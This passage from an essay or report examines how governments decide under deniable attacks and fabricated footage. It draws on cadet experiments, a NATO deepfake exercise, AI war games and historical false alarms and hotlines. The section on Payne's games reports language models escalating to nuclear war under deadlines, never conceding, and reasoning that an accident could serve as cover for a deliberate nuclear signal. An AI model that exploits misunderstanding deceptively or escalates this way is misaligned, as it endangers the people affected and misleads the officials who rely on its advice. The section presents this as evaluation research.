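A government may be sure that an attack happened but be unable to prove who was behind it. In *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone*, Sukin and Hedgecock (2026) studied attacks whose sponsors can deny involvement. They gave 735 West Point cadets a story about an attack on American forces in Somalia, with four soldiers and eight civilians among the casualties. In different versions, the attacker was the Iranian army, an insurgent group sponsored by Iran, or an insurgent group with no named sponsor, and it used either armed force or a cyberattack. Each cadet chose one response from the same list, from doing nothing to an armed attack on a state.

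Sukin and Hedgecock counted a response as escalation if it was more open than the attack, for instance using armed force after a cyberattack or striking a sponsor instead of its proxy. By this measure, 40.7% of cadets escalated after a cyberattack and 5.0% after an armed attack. After attacks by insurgents, 27.5% escalated, compared with 13.5% after attacks by the Iranian army.

However, the replies to deniable attacks were milder in absolute terms. An armed attack on Iran had the support of 27% of cadets when the Iranian army had struck, but only 7% when the attacker was a group with known ties to Iran, even though 71% of the cadets who read that version thought the ties were strong. One cadet preferred to hit the insurgents as a way of "getting the point across in the safest manner".

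Some of the difference in escalation comes from how Sukin and Hedgecock measured it, because a mild attack leaves more room for a harsher reply. For attacks by Iranian-sponsored insurgents, for example, cadets choosing at random would have escalated 43% of the time after a cyberattack and 29% after an armed one, a gap of 14 points. The actual figures were 54% and 9%, a gap of 45 points, so most of the difference remains after allowing for the way it was measured.

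People who are in doubt may therefore retaliate on a small scale rather than wait or retaliate in full. This limits the damage if the government has blamed the wrong country, but it is still an attack, and it gives the victim a reason to respond. If the clip that prompted it was fabricated, a response that seemed cautious would start a real exchange of attacks.

These findings on deniable attacks are only weak evidence about fake footage, because the cadets knew that the attack had happened and only its sponsor was in dispute. Sukin and Hedgecock mention false-flag and misinformation operations as other ways to create deniability, but they tested only cyberattacks and proxies. Cadets also tend to be more hawkish than civilians and have no command experience. Still, junior officers help decide on low-level retaliation in the field, and most of these cadets were within two years of becoming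 junior officers. Their answers are better evidence of what a subordinate might do before national leaders have formed a view than of what a president would do.

### One video in a NATO exercise

All of these experiments used written scenarios or open fictions. Rauschenbach, in *Reality Defender Joins NATO's Cognitive Warfare Experimentation*, describes an exercise in which experienced operational planners, the staff who turn a commander's aims into plans for military operations, worked through a fictional crisis in late 2025. They had detailed, verified reports that there was no imminent threat, but they also saw a fabricated news video. According to Rauschenbach, they repeatedly trusted the video over the reports and ordered military action because of it.

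If this result is right, it is the most worrying in this field, because the planners ignored a source better than the clip. In the real cases from 2022 to 2026, officials who had a better source seem to have used it.

But Rauschenbach runs the public sector business of Reality Defender, which sells deepfake detection software and made the video for the exercise. The company would have had little reason to publicise the exercise if the planners had recognised the video as fake. Biometric Update's *With NATO experiment, Reality Defender exposes military’s deepfake weakness* repeated the story, but it drew on the company's post.

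Reality Defender places the exercise in the Innovation Continuum, a series of NATO technology trials, and NATO's own publications confirm that the series took place. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO’s Innovation Continuum 2025 Culminates in SHINE Event* (2025) describes the last stage of that year's series, a week of demonstrations and experiments at a university in Istanbul in October. *Innovation Continuum 2025 successfully wraps up in Türkiye*, from the NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA), adds that earlier stages took place in Canada and Portugal. Rauschenbach doesn't say at which stage the planners saw the video, so the result is hard to match to an event that NATO has described.

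Rauschenbach also doesn't say how many planners took part, how long they had, or what a comparison group did. Without a group that saw the same reports but no video, nobody can tell how many planners would have ordered action anyway. Rauschenbach blames the combination of deepfakes and time pressure, but the organisers would have needed a group with the same video and more time to show that time pressure mattered. The planners also had to deal with hostile AI analysis tools, which may have misled them as much as the video did.

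Players in an exercise have reason to expect an attack, because organisers usually plan for something to happen and often use news videos to move the story along. A clip that should leave a calm leader only 18% sure of an attack should leave planners who already put the chance at 60% about 75% sure. The verified reports should have lowered both figures, so this expectation doesn't fully excuse the planners, but it could explain why they would act in a game and hold back at work.

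The exercise is best treated as an anecdote from a source with a stake in the matter. It makes it plausible that trained staff can follow a fake even with accurate reports in front of them, but it can't show how often they would or whether one phone call would have stopped them.

### Deadlines in games between AI models

Language models can play the same nuclear crisis with and without a deadline, which would be hard to arrange with a few dozen generals. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides simultaneously chose an action from a list that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored each action, with 125 for nuclear signalling, 450 for using tactical nuclear weapons, 850 for threatening strategic nuclear strikes and 1,000 for full strategic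 nuclear war. The models saw only descriptions of the actions, not the scores.

Twelve games had a deadline and nine did not. GPT-5.2 changed the most, showing restraint in open-ended games but behaving like the other models under a deadline. Its median highest score per game was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one. It crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. It lost all of its open-ended games against the other models and won 75% of those with a deadline. The deadline didn't make every model more aggressive, since Claude Sonnet 4 reached about 850 in both conditions.

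A deadline in these games was the turn after which the result became final, so a losing model had a reason to gamble before then. Half of the deadline games ended within two turns of the limit. The deadline did not reduce the models' capacity to think, because they could generate as much reasoning in the last turn as in the first. Their position was similar to that of a leader who fears that a ceasefire will freeze a bad front line, but not to that of a leader who has an hour to answer a video. The games are therefore only indirect evidence about the effects of having less time to decide.

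Payne also built the deadlines into particular scenarios, such as a fight for a regime's survival, instead of running each scenario with and without a deadline. He acknowledges that he therefore can't cleanly separate the deadline's effect from the scenario's, but argues that GPT-5.2's behavior changed consistently enough across scenarios for the deadline to be the likelier cause. That is reasonable, although 21 games is a small sample when a computer could play hundreds.

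The games also included something closer to a false signal. The software occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, to represent an accident or an unauthorised act. The model's side knew what had happened, but its opponent saw only the action, much as a government might see a forged video of the other side moving launchers. Accidents occurred in 86% of the games. Both times GPT-5.2 reached full nuclear war, it had chosen a less aggressive action, which an accident escalated.

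The models' written reasoning suggests that they did not always try to clear up such accidents. In one game GPT-5.2's reasoning treated its own accident as a chance to appear unpredictable, and Claude's described an accident as possible cover for a deliberate nuclear signal. Schelling hoped that two nervous sides would talk until each understood the other, but a player that sees an advantage in the misunderstanding has less reason to talk.

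The models could also describe the risk and still fail to avoid it. At turn 13 of one deadline game, GPT-5.2 warned that the "existential framing and time pressure risk biasing assessments toward worst-case interpretations". Six turns later it chose an expanded nuclear campaign, which an accident then turned into full nuclear war. Warning a leader against haste may have just as little effect if nothing else about the situation changes.

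The games are not a forecast of what human leaders would do. Payne cites an earlier comparison in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in an imagined crisis between the United States and China. In more than 300 turns of his own games, the models never chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal concession to complete surrender. Kennedy and Khrushchev both made concessions during the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962.

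The games matter more for governments that let such models draft options for officials. A government might test a model on an open-ended crisis, find that it recommends restraint, and then consult it in a crisis with a deadline. Payne concludes that evaluators should test models with and without time limits. Newer models may behave differently, which is another reason to repeat the tests.

### The missing experiment

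No published experiment seems to have shown officials both fabricated and genuine footage and varied the time they had to decide. The NATO exercise exposed professionals to a fake under time pressure, but apparently had no comparison groups. The surveys of officials had comparison groups but no footage that anyone might take for real. Payne varied deadlines but had no human participants.

A basic experiment would need four groups of officials, one for each combination of fake video or no fake video and short or long deadline. Suppose that 30% of officials would order the use of force in the group with both the fake and the short deadline, and 10% in each of the other groups. Researchers would then need about 95 decisions per group, or 380 in all, for an 80% chance of detecting that the fake increased orders to use force more under the short deadline than under the long one. If officials decided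 in teams of five, as they might in a real crisis, the experiment would need 1,900 people.

Two more groups should see genuine footage of an attack, so that the experiment measures how often officials dismiss real footage as well as how often they act on a fake. It could then show whether a warning about deepfakes makes officials more accurate or just slower to believe any footage.

Sharon Weiner, a political scientist, and Moritz Kütt, a physicist, have already built a virtual-reality simulation in which the participant is the American president, learns that missiles are on the way and has minutes to choose a response. The simulation puts participants under pressure that a questionnaire lacks, and researchers could add a news feed showing a fake or a genuine clip.

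Suitable participants are harder to find. Researchers recruited 826 government employees online for the experiment with the polls, which would be enough if each of them decided alone. But few of those employees will brief a president during an attack, and the people who might are unlikely to spend an afternoon in a university's headset study. Governments could require them to take part during crisis training and publish the results without naming anyone.

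## Procedures that slowed decisions, and when the delay helped

No experiment has shown whether extra time improves officials' decisions about a doubtful attack, so the best evidence is historical. Governments have used many buffers, meaning rules, channels or habits that put time or a second check between alarming news and an irreversible decision. Some probably prevented disasters, others went unused, and at least one contributed to a massacre.

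### A test for useful delay

Delay is useful if the added time brings new information or a wider range of options, at a cost that leaders can tolerate. The rule for when it pays to wait, (1 − p) × q × L > p × c, covers only the information. It compares the chance of exposing a false report with the cost of holding back after a real attack. But time can also produce a better response to a real attack. If r is the chance of finding one and G is the loss it would avoid, the leader should wait if

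(1 − p) × q × L + p × r × G > p × c

With the earlier figures (q = 0.8, L = 100, c = 50), a leader should wait when less than about 62% sure that the attack is real. If there is also a 50% chance (r) of finding a response that avoids a loss of 60 (G), the threshold rises to 80%. A leader who is certain of the facts should still wait if r × G exceeds c.

A longer list of options can also make a decision worse. In *The Risk of Relying on Cooler Heads to Prevail in Nuclear War*, Post, Slovic and McDermott describe an experiment about an imagined war with Iran that the United States was expected to win without nuclear weapons. Participants could continue the ground war or end it quickly with a nuclear strike. When the researchers added a strike that would kill 100,000 civilians alongside one that would kill two million, more participants chose to use nuclear weapons, and 37.4% changed their preference,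 because the smaller strike seemed merciful by comparison. Extra options are therefore most useful when they include something less violent than the leader was already inclined to do.

### Six days in October 1962

On 14 October 1962 an American U-2 spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites under construction in Cuba. Kennedy saw the evidence two days later and called together the advisers later known as the Executive Committee, or ExComm. Because the photographs had already established the facts, waiting could help mainly by giving them time to find a better response.

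Kennedy's secret recordings of the meetings show that he expected to order an air strike on the first day. "We're going to take out these missiles," he said, and most of his advisers also leaned that way. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, raised the idea of a naval blockade that evening. Over the next few days the air strike looked worse. The military wanted to hit airfields and air defences as well as missiles, which would have meant hundreds of sorties and perhaps an invasion. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, compared a surprise attack on a small country to Pearl Harbor.

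By 20 October Kennedy had chosen the blockade. The next day the general who would have commanded the air strike told him that even a successful strike would probably leave some missiles intact. A blockade would stop further weapons from arriving, and Kennedy could still order the air strike if it failed.

The delay gave Soviet crews time to make more missiles ready. By 27 October the CIA judged that most of the medium-range missile sites were operational, so an air strike late in the crisis would have faced many more usable missiles than one on 17 October. Kennedy accepted that disadvantage, and nothing suggests that having more usable missiles made Khrushchev more willing to fire them.

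After six days of study, Kennedy and his advisers did not know how strong the Soviet force in Cuba was. The CIA estimated about 10,000 troops, but there were about 42,000, with dozens of short-range nuclear weapons that they could have used against an invading army. Americans learned this only decades later. The delay still helped Kennedy because it led him to an option he could reverse if his information turned out to be wrong.

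The six days depended on secrecy, which later officials envied. The historian Michael Beschloss, quoted by Livingston, says Kennedy had time to consider the options "in quiet, without public hysteria". Kennedy kept campaigning, then claimed to have a cold so he could leave an event and return to Washington. Secrecy also ruled out some kinds of diplomacy. When the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, visited the White House on 18 October, Kennedy did not mention the photographs. Some advisers had suggested approaching Khrushchev privately first, but that would have warned him that the Americans knew.

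### Messages that took half a day

After Kennedy's speech on 22 October, the two leaders needed to communicate quickly and couldn't. According to Livingston, a message took six to eight hours to send and translate, while Smithsonian Magazine's *There Never Was Such a Thing as a Red Phone* gives a figure of up to twelve hours. Historian James Hershberg told Marketplace's *Answer the red phone!* (2013) that messages went by Western Union, the commercial telegraph company.

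This delay gave leaders no new information or options, and it meant they were answering outdated positions. On Friday 26 October, Khrushchev sent a long, conciliatory letter offering to withdraw the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. On Saturday morning, before Kennedy had replied, Radio Moscow broadcast a second letter that also demanded the removal of American missiles from Turkey. Later that day, a Soviet anti-aircraft battery shot down a U-2 over Cuba and killed its pilot.

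During the Cuban missile crisis, ExComm agreed that if an American reconnaissance plane was shot down over Cuba, American aircraft would destroy the battery responsible. When a U-2 was shot down days later, Kennedy held off. The Soviet officers in Cuba had fired without asking Moscow, so retaliation would have punished Khrushchev for something he hadn't ordered. A plan made calmly in advance can still be bad if it leaves a leader no time to learn such facts.

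By Sunday 28 October, Khrushchev feared that the Americans were about to attack. McNamara recalled that Khrushchev told Radio Moscow to hold its transmitter open for his acceptance of a deal, to save the hours needed to encode, send and decode a message. American monitors listened to the station constantly, and CIA's *Message from Moscow* describes how they worked with British partners to pick up the broadcast. Marvin Kalb, the CBS correspondent in Moscow, had guessed what was coming and booked a line to New York. He translated the announcement as it went out, while Kennedy and his advisers listened in the White House.

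Radio was fast but public. Khrushchev's Saturday broadcast told the world about his demand over Turkey, which made it harder for Kennedy to accept openly. Kennedy accepted it in secret that night, through a meeting between his brother and the Soviet ambassador. The two governments needed to communicate quickly with each other and keep their negotiations private from their publics. In 1962 they had plenty of privacy but communicated very slowly, while governments today may be able to communicate quickly but have too little privacy.

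### Treaties that required a wait

Before the First World War, William Jennings Bryan, the American secretary of state, tried to make delay compulsory. In 1913 and 1914 he negotiated treaties with about thirty countries, including Britain and France. If diplomacy failed to settle a dispute, a standing commission of five would have a year to investigate and report, and neither country could go to war until it reported. Afterwards each was free to act as it liked, but Bryan thought few governments would still want to fight by then.

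The Bryan treaties can hardly be credited with preventing a war. Germany never signed one. When a German submarine sank the liner Lusitania in May 1915, killing 128 Americans, Bryan wanted to offer Germany the same kind of inquiry anyway. He resigned in June because he thought President Woodrow Wilson's protests risked war. The United States did not enter the war until April 1917, so Wilson had almost two years to think without any treaty. The only known use of a Bryan commission was to decide how much Chile should pay the families of two people killed by a car bomb in Washington in 1976.

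After the war, Article 12 of the League of Nations Covenant applied a similar idea to all League members. They had to submit any dangerous dispute to arbitration or to the League's Council, which had six months to report. They also promised not to go to war until three months after the decision or report. In theory, this gave tempers up to nine months to cool.

Delay seems to have helped in October 1925. After a shooting on their border, Greek troops marched into Bulgaria, which appealed to the League. The Council's president, Aristide Briand, sent both governments a telegram reminding them of their obligations, and Greece called off an attack on the town of Petrich hours before it was due to begin. The Council then gave Greece 60 hours to withdraw, and it complied. The telegram gave the Council time to act, but Greece was also a small country that Britain and France could easily have blockaded.

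Japan's army began to seize the Chinese region of Manchuria in September 1931, and China appealed to the League of Nations within days. The League's investigators reported about a year later, by which time Japan had occupied the whole region and set up a puppet government. Japan never declared war, which made it easier to deny that it had broken its treaty promises. The investigation was careful and its findings were largely accurate, but the delay benefited Japan, which was already fighting.

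The year-long inquiry in Bryan's treaties would expose almost any fabricated video, so the treaties would suit a dispute that began with one. But a government that believes its enemy is still attacking can't be expected to wait a year. A required delay is easier to observe if it lasts hours and applies to retaliation but not to self-defence.

### The hotline and why it used text

Eight months after the missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct link between their capitals. The White House (1963) called it a first step towards reducing the risk of war "by accident or miscalculation". The United States wanted to keep the line mainly for emergencies, such as a military crisis moving too fast for normal diplomacy, according to Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*.

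The link was a pair of teletype machines. According to the American broadcaster VOA, its designers chose text to speed up written messages and slow down conversation, because leaders talking live might mistranslate or lose their tempers. Written messages went straight to official translators, who could study them before anyone replied. This put the delay in the right place, because messages arrived in minutes and recipients could use the hours saved to think.

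The hotline had its first serious test in June 1967, when Israel fought Egypt, Syria and Jordan. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty, off the Egyptian coast and killed 34 of its crew. Officials in Washington did not know at first who was responsible, but Israel soon admitted to the attack and called it a mistake. President Lyndon Johnson then used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that American aircraft were flying towards the ship only to investigate. Kosygin passed this on to Egypt. Without these messages, the Soviets or Egyptians might have taken the planes for the start of an American intervention.

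Two days later Kosygin warned over the hotline that the Soviet Union might take "necessary actions, including military". Johnson's advisers checked the Russian text to make sure it contained the word "military", which it did. On a telephone call they would have had to rely on an interpreter's first attempt. Johnson moved the Sixth Fleet closer to Syria, so the pause made the Americans surer of the threat but did not soften their response.

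Since 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, have also exchanged routine notices of missile tests and other military activity through Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which are staffed day and night. If one side announces a test a day ahead, the other doesn't have to work out what the missile is when it appears on radar. The centres are poorly suited to arguments between leaders, but they reduce the number of harmless events that could start one. Some arrangements of this kind were secret. National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) published a 1976 protocol on urgent messages about nuclear incidents, which may have stayed entirely secret until 2013.

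### The military line between India and Pakistan

The directors general of military operations in the Indian and Pakistani armies have their own hotline. In 2025 it helped the two countries end a conflict that had already escalated further than any between them in decades.

On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India struck Pakistan fifteen days later. The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025) observes that the debate during those two weeks was about the form and scale of India's response, since nearly everyone expected an attack. India released little evidence linking Pakistan to the gunmen, so outsiders learned little from the delay. The delay may have saved lives, because Pakistan reportedly emptied buildings that India was likely to hit. It also gave Pakistan's air force time to prepare, and that air force probably shot down several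 Indian aircraft on the first day.

Once the fighting began, each side tried to limit it, but they disagreed about who was responding to whom. India said Pakistan had launched drones on the night of 7 May, and India attacked Pakistani air defences the next morning in response. Pakistan denied the drone attack, so the Pakistani public saw India's response as new aggression. Fakes also circulated during the fighting, but this misunderstanding could have arisen without them.

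India's director general of military operations said he was preparing to war-game the night's events with his staff on 10 May when his Pakistani counterpart sent him a message on the hotline (The Week, *Hotline message sent to Pak DGMO highlighting violation of May 10 understanding*, 2025). Dawn quotes India's foreign secretary as saying that the two spoke at 15:35 Indian time and agreed to stop all firing at 17:00, which left 85 minutes to get the order to units along the border. They arranged to speak again two days later, and when India accused Pakistan of breaking the agreement, it complained over the same hotline.

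Once India and Pakistan had decided to stop, the generals' hotline let them agree quickly on a time, and on whom to call when someone fired anyway. The hotline did not produce the decision itself. It had been available throughout the four days, and the United States put pressure on both governments in the last hours. Vice President JD Vance called India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, on 9 May after American intelligence pointed to a high chance of dramatic escalation. Trump announced the ceasefire as an American achievement, according to the Arms Control Association's *Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange*.

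### Checking alarms against other sensors

Military warning systems have produced false reports of attack for as long as they have existed, and officers have had to reject those reports within minutes. The table lists five examples.

| Date and country | What the system reported | Cause | Why officers dismissed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1978, Soviet Union | Missile attack from China | Radar commander ran training data during a VIP visit | Army command centre cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the predicted impact |
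| November 1979, United States | Mass attack, with over 200 missiles from submarines | Test scenario reached the live display | Satellites and radars detected no launches |
| June 1980, United States | 2, then 200 missiles from submarines | Faulty computer chip, apparently | Sensors detected nothing unusual |
| September 1983, Soviet Union | Several missiles from the United States | Software misread the light reaching a satellite | No visual confirmation, and too few missiles |
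| January 1995, Russia | One rocket off northern Norway | Scientific launch, and a notice that did not reach the operators | Officers tracked it and judged it harmless |

The November 1979 alarm began on a computer at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado and passed automatically to other command centres. Defence Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter in a memo forwarded with *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979) that those centres also received data directly from the sensors. Within a minute, officials there saw that the satellites and radars were working normally and showed no attack. They declared the alarm false in less than six minutes.

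Intelligence analysts apply the same principle when they look for sources that could not have copied one another. Screens in several command centres showed an attack, but they all drew on the test scenario on NORAD's computer. The satellites were a second source. Six minutes were enough because the satellites were already connected when the alarm began.

At three in the morning, Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, got a telephone call from his military assistant, William Odom. Odom told him that 250 Soviet missiles were on their way, and then that there were 2,200. Brzezinski knew that the president would have three to seven minutes to decide, but he waited for confirmation. A minute before Brzezinski planned to call Carter, Odom called again to say that other systems showed no launches.

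The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), which takes the story from the memoirs of the former CIA director Robert Gates, dates the call to Brzezinski to November 1979. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association dates it to 3 June 1980 (Kimball, 2019). June fits better, since the November alarm came in the daytime. By Gates's account, Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back and had asked Odom to make sure the bombers were taking off. He still followed his rule of getting confirmation before waking the president.

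Forces took precautions while the checks continued. In November ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without him aboard. In June bomber crews started their engines. Such measures protect forces from a real attack, but an adversary may detect them. The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that the November alert was "fraught with a tremendous danger". The Americans replied that his message was inaccurate and unacceptable. Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, thought the reply gratuitously insulting and was disturbed by the complacency about false alerts. When a journalist asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might react to an American alert and set off a chain reaction, an official could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

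Some alarms began with real launches that were given the wrong explanation. In March 1980 the Soviet Union launched missiles from the Kuril Islands. This was not unusual, but Odom (1980) told Brzezinski in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that the area one of them might reach included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. American commanders held an emergency conference. Dumbacher imagines deepfakes that give a launch like this one the wrong explanation.

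### How much Petrov prevented

The best-known false alarm occurred on 26 September 1983, at a tense time when the United States was about to deploy new missiles in Europe. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the command centre for Soviet warning satellites when the computer showed a launch from the United States, then several more. His crew checked the equipment and found no fault, but the satellite picture did not confirm the launches. Petrov reported that the alarm was false.

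Petrov gave several reasons for doubting the warning. A surprise attack was unlikely, even then, and the Americans would not start a nuclear war with a handful of missiles. The satellite system was also new, and he did not fully trust it. He was reasoning from the base rate, which Pakistan's defence minister failed to do in 2016, and from how poorly the evidence fitted a real attack.

Pavel Podvig, who studies Russian nuclear forces, thinks the common claim that Petrov prevented a nuclear war exaggerates the danger (*Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, 2025). He explains that the alarm seems to have gone automatically to the General Staff, where others would probably have recognised it as false too. Even if they hadn't, the most they could have asked for at that stage was a "preliminary command", which makes it physically possible to transmit a launch order but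 does not give one. The Soviet procedure was then to wait for positive evidence of an attack, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Chatham House also describes the preliminary command as the step that Petrov's report prevented.

Podvig has similar doubts about the Norwegian rocket. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his "little black case", the terminal through which a Russian leader authorises nuclear use, for the first time. *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (Russia Matters, 2020) quotes a former CIA official who called the episode "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age". Podvig found no disinterested source confirming that anyone activated the terminals that day, and some evidence that officials demonstrated one to Yeltsin the day after. The Russian news agency Interfax reported that missile defences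 had shot the rocket down, though Russia had none in the region, and withdrew the story about an hour later.

Norway had sent notice of the launch, so a safeguard existed, but the notice did not reach the radar crew. Norway changed its notification procedure afterwards.

Podvig argues that unreliable Soviet equipment made its operators safer because they knew it made mistakes. In the mid-1970s a malfunction sent about thirty missile command centres an order to go on combat alert, and only one obeyed. By the same logic, an American warning system with a better record could be more dangerous when it fails, because its operators may be less inclined to question it. This resembles the argument that leaders become more cautious when fakes are common. But distrust only protects people who have another source to check and who remember that the next alarm may be real.

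### A missile lands in Pakistan

On the evening of 9 March 2022, an Indian cruise missile crossed into Pakistan and crashed near the city of Mian Channu. Pakistan's air force had tracked it for about seven minutes. The missile carried no warhead and killed nobody. Pakistan did not fire back (Kimball, 2022, *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan*).

Pakistan's military spokesman said the next day that the missile was certainly unarmed and that he would leave it to India to explain its intentions, according to Stimson Center's *Political incentives will determine the next India-Pakistan missile agreement*. India took 48 hours to confirm that it had fired the missile by accident during maintenance. India never used the military hotline, according to several media reports cited in South Asian Voices' *The Luck Factor Preventing Nuclear War in South Asia*.

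Pakistan's delay in responding to India's accidental launch of a cruise missile clearly helped. Within hours Pakistan had the wreckage and could see that no other missiles had followed, so waiting brought good information and did Pakistan almost no harm. India's silence was useless because it left Pakistan's generals to guess for two days. A 2005 agreement requires the two countries to warn each other of ballistic missile tests, but it doesn't cover accidental launches of cruise missiles.

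India later dismissed three air force officers for departing from procedure. The Atlantic Council's *The Indian missile launch in Pakistan* argues that the crew more likely launched the missile without authority. Pakistan couldn't have known that evening which explanation was right, but neither called for immediate retaliation.

Relations between India and Pakistan were relatively calm in March 2022. If the same missile had landed on 9 May 2025, Pakistan would have had strong reason to think it was part of an attack.

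### The dispute over alert levels

These checks have to finish before a leader must decide. American satellites can give 25 to 30 minutes' warning of missiles launched from Russia, but detecting and assessing the launch and reaching the president take up much of that. The warning is much shorter for missiles fired from submarines near the coast. In October 1979 a radar indicated a missile launched off Oregon, and Odom told Brzezinski it had made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes".

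The time limit on a nuclear decision comes partly from geography and partly from policy. In the late 1970s American planners adopted an option called launch under attack, which meant firing land-based missiles after an attack had begun but before it destroyed them. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who studied nuclear command, argued that this weakened an older safeguard that required the United States to confirm first that an attack was in progress or had already occurred. He and other critics wanted to take missiles off alert, for instance by storing warheads separately, so that nobody could launch them within minutes. The scholar Scott Sagan thought the 1979 and 1980 alarms could have ended worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis.

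Supporters of keeping missiles on alert reply that missiles which cannot launch quickly invite an attack, and that a government which had taken its missiles off alert would want to put them back as soon as a crisis began. The other side would see this and might do the same or strike first, which is Schelling's reciprocal fear again. Taking missiles off alert could therefore make a crisis more dangerous, even if it made peacetime safer.

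Podvig (2004), in *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch*, accepts that danger but blames it on verification. If inspectors can see that a missile is off alert, the adversary can also see it going back on. He proposes that each country reduce its readiness in ways the other cannot detect, for example by keeping submarines out of range of their targets without saying where they are. These measures can't reassure an adversary, but he thinks they don't have to, because their purpose is to prevent a country from launching its own missiles by mistake.

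Soviet planning is some evidence that a nuclear power can wait before launching. In the late 1960s, Soviet planners considered launch on warning and rejected it, relying instead on missiles in hardened silos that could survive an attack. One Soviet document estimated that only about 15% of the country's mobile launchers would survive, but that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. According to Podvig, Soviet leaders therefore did not have to use their weapons before they lost them. Since 2020, however, Russia's published doctrine has allowed a nuclear response to reliable data on a missile launch, and a 2024 version extended this to a mass launch of aircraft and other weapons. Podvig suspects this is meant partly to make attackers uncertain.

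The objection about re-alerting applies strongly to plans for visible, mutual reductions in alert, but only weakly to Podvig's version. It doesn't apply to a rule that keeps the missiles ready but requires a second official to agree before launch. Post, Slovic and McDermott want time for deliberation, formal consultation and structured dissent, partly because anger makes people more willing to take risks. In a military sample, 89% expected to feel high levels of anger if an adversary escalated sharply, while only 29% expected high levels of fear. But a president with five minutes can't consult anyone properly, so these reforms depend on the decision not to launch on warning.

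### When a second check cost lives

In Bosnia in 1995, NATO aircraft could attack only if both NATO and the United Nations agreed, an arrangement officials called the "dual key". There were good reasons for this buffer, as UN peacekeepers were scattered in small groups across the country and Serb forces had taken hundreds of them hostage after air strikes that May.

When Serb forces advanced on the safe area of Srebrenica in early July, its Dutch peacekeepers asked for air support several times over five days. UN commanders discouraged or refused the requests, and on the evening of 10 July the senior general decided to wait until morning. Aircraft dropped a few bombs on the afternoon of 11 July. The UN stopped the attack after the Serbs threatened to kill captured Dutch soldiers, and the town fell that day. Serb forces then murdered about 8,000 Bosniak men and boys.

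Commanders learned almost nothing useful by waiting, since the peacekeepers could see the Serb advance. The commanders also had fewer options as the Serbs gained ground. Nobody can be sure that earlier bombing would have saved the town. In a 1999 report, the UN nevertheless blamed its own reluctance to use air power, among other failures.

Seven weeks later the same system worked much better. A mortar shell killed dozens of people at a market in Sarajevo on 28 August. UN investigators took about a day to conclude that Serb forces had fired it, while British peacekeepers left exposed positions near Gorazde. NATO began bombing on 30 August. By then governments had moved the UN's half of the decision from civilian officials to generals, and the commanders knew what had to happen before the bombing could start.

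### The crises that ended well

We should be cautious about most of these examples. Historians study the Cuban missile crisis and the false alarms as successes because no nuclear war followed, but the same procedures would look reckless if one had. McDermott makes a similar point about deterrence, which has held for more than seventy years with no guarantee that it will continue to.

Delay has also preceded disasters. In 1914 Austria-Hungary waited almost four weeks after Franz Ferdinand's assassination before sending its ultimatum to Serbia, and its ministers used part of that time to draft demands they expected Serbia to reject. They had more time than Kennedy but ended up with fewer options. Kennedy's committee did better partly because its members disagreed and he let them.

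The record is also still growing. The public did not learn until 2012 that an American warning system had produced a false alert on 28 May 1980, and the details remain classified. Podvig calls the Soviet record fragmentary, though he is fairly confident that the most serious incidents have become public. Records of a worse near miss may still be secret, probably in a country that has never opened its archives.

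The skepticism people admire in Petrov has failed elsewhere. Shortly after seven in the morning on 7 December 1941, two American soldiers at a radar station in Hawaii detected a large group of aircraft approaching from the north. They telephoned Lieutenant Kermit Tyler, who knew that American bombers were due from California that morning. An attack was unlikely, the equipment was new and there was a harmless explanation, so he told them not to worry. The first Japanese bombs fell on Pearl Harbor about fifty minutes after the soldiers detected the aircraft.

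## Present-day checks on fabricated war footage

Lieutenant Tyler dismissed the radar report at Pearl Harbor without comparing it with anything else. Today, a government that receives a video of an attack can check it in several ways. The times below are rough estimates.

| Check | Time needed | Who can use it in the first hour | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the unit on the spot | Minutes | That unit's own government | The unit may be out of contact or lying |
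| Open-source verification | Minutes for old clips, otherwise hours or days | Trained analysts | A fake can show a real place |
| Detection software | Seconds | Anyone | Missed fakes and false alarms |
| Provenance record | Seconds | Anyone, if the file has one | Most files have none |
| Platform rules | Hours or days | The platform | People have already seen the post |

### Asking the unit, and denying the story

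A government can check a clip by calling the ship or base it shows, without examining the video. A call was enough to answer Trump's question about the burning carrier. But this check is reliable only if the unit has no reason to lie. A Russian general who called the units behind the flag-raising videos in Ukraine would have reached the people who made them. He would have done better to ask for something harder to prepare, such as live drone video of a street he chose.

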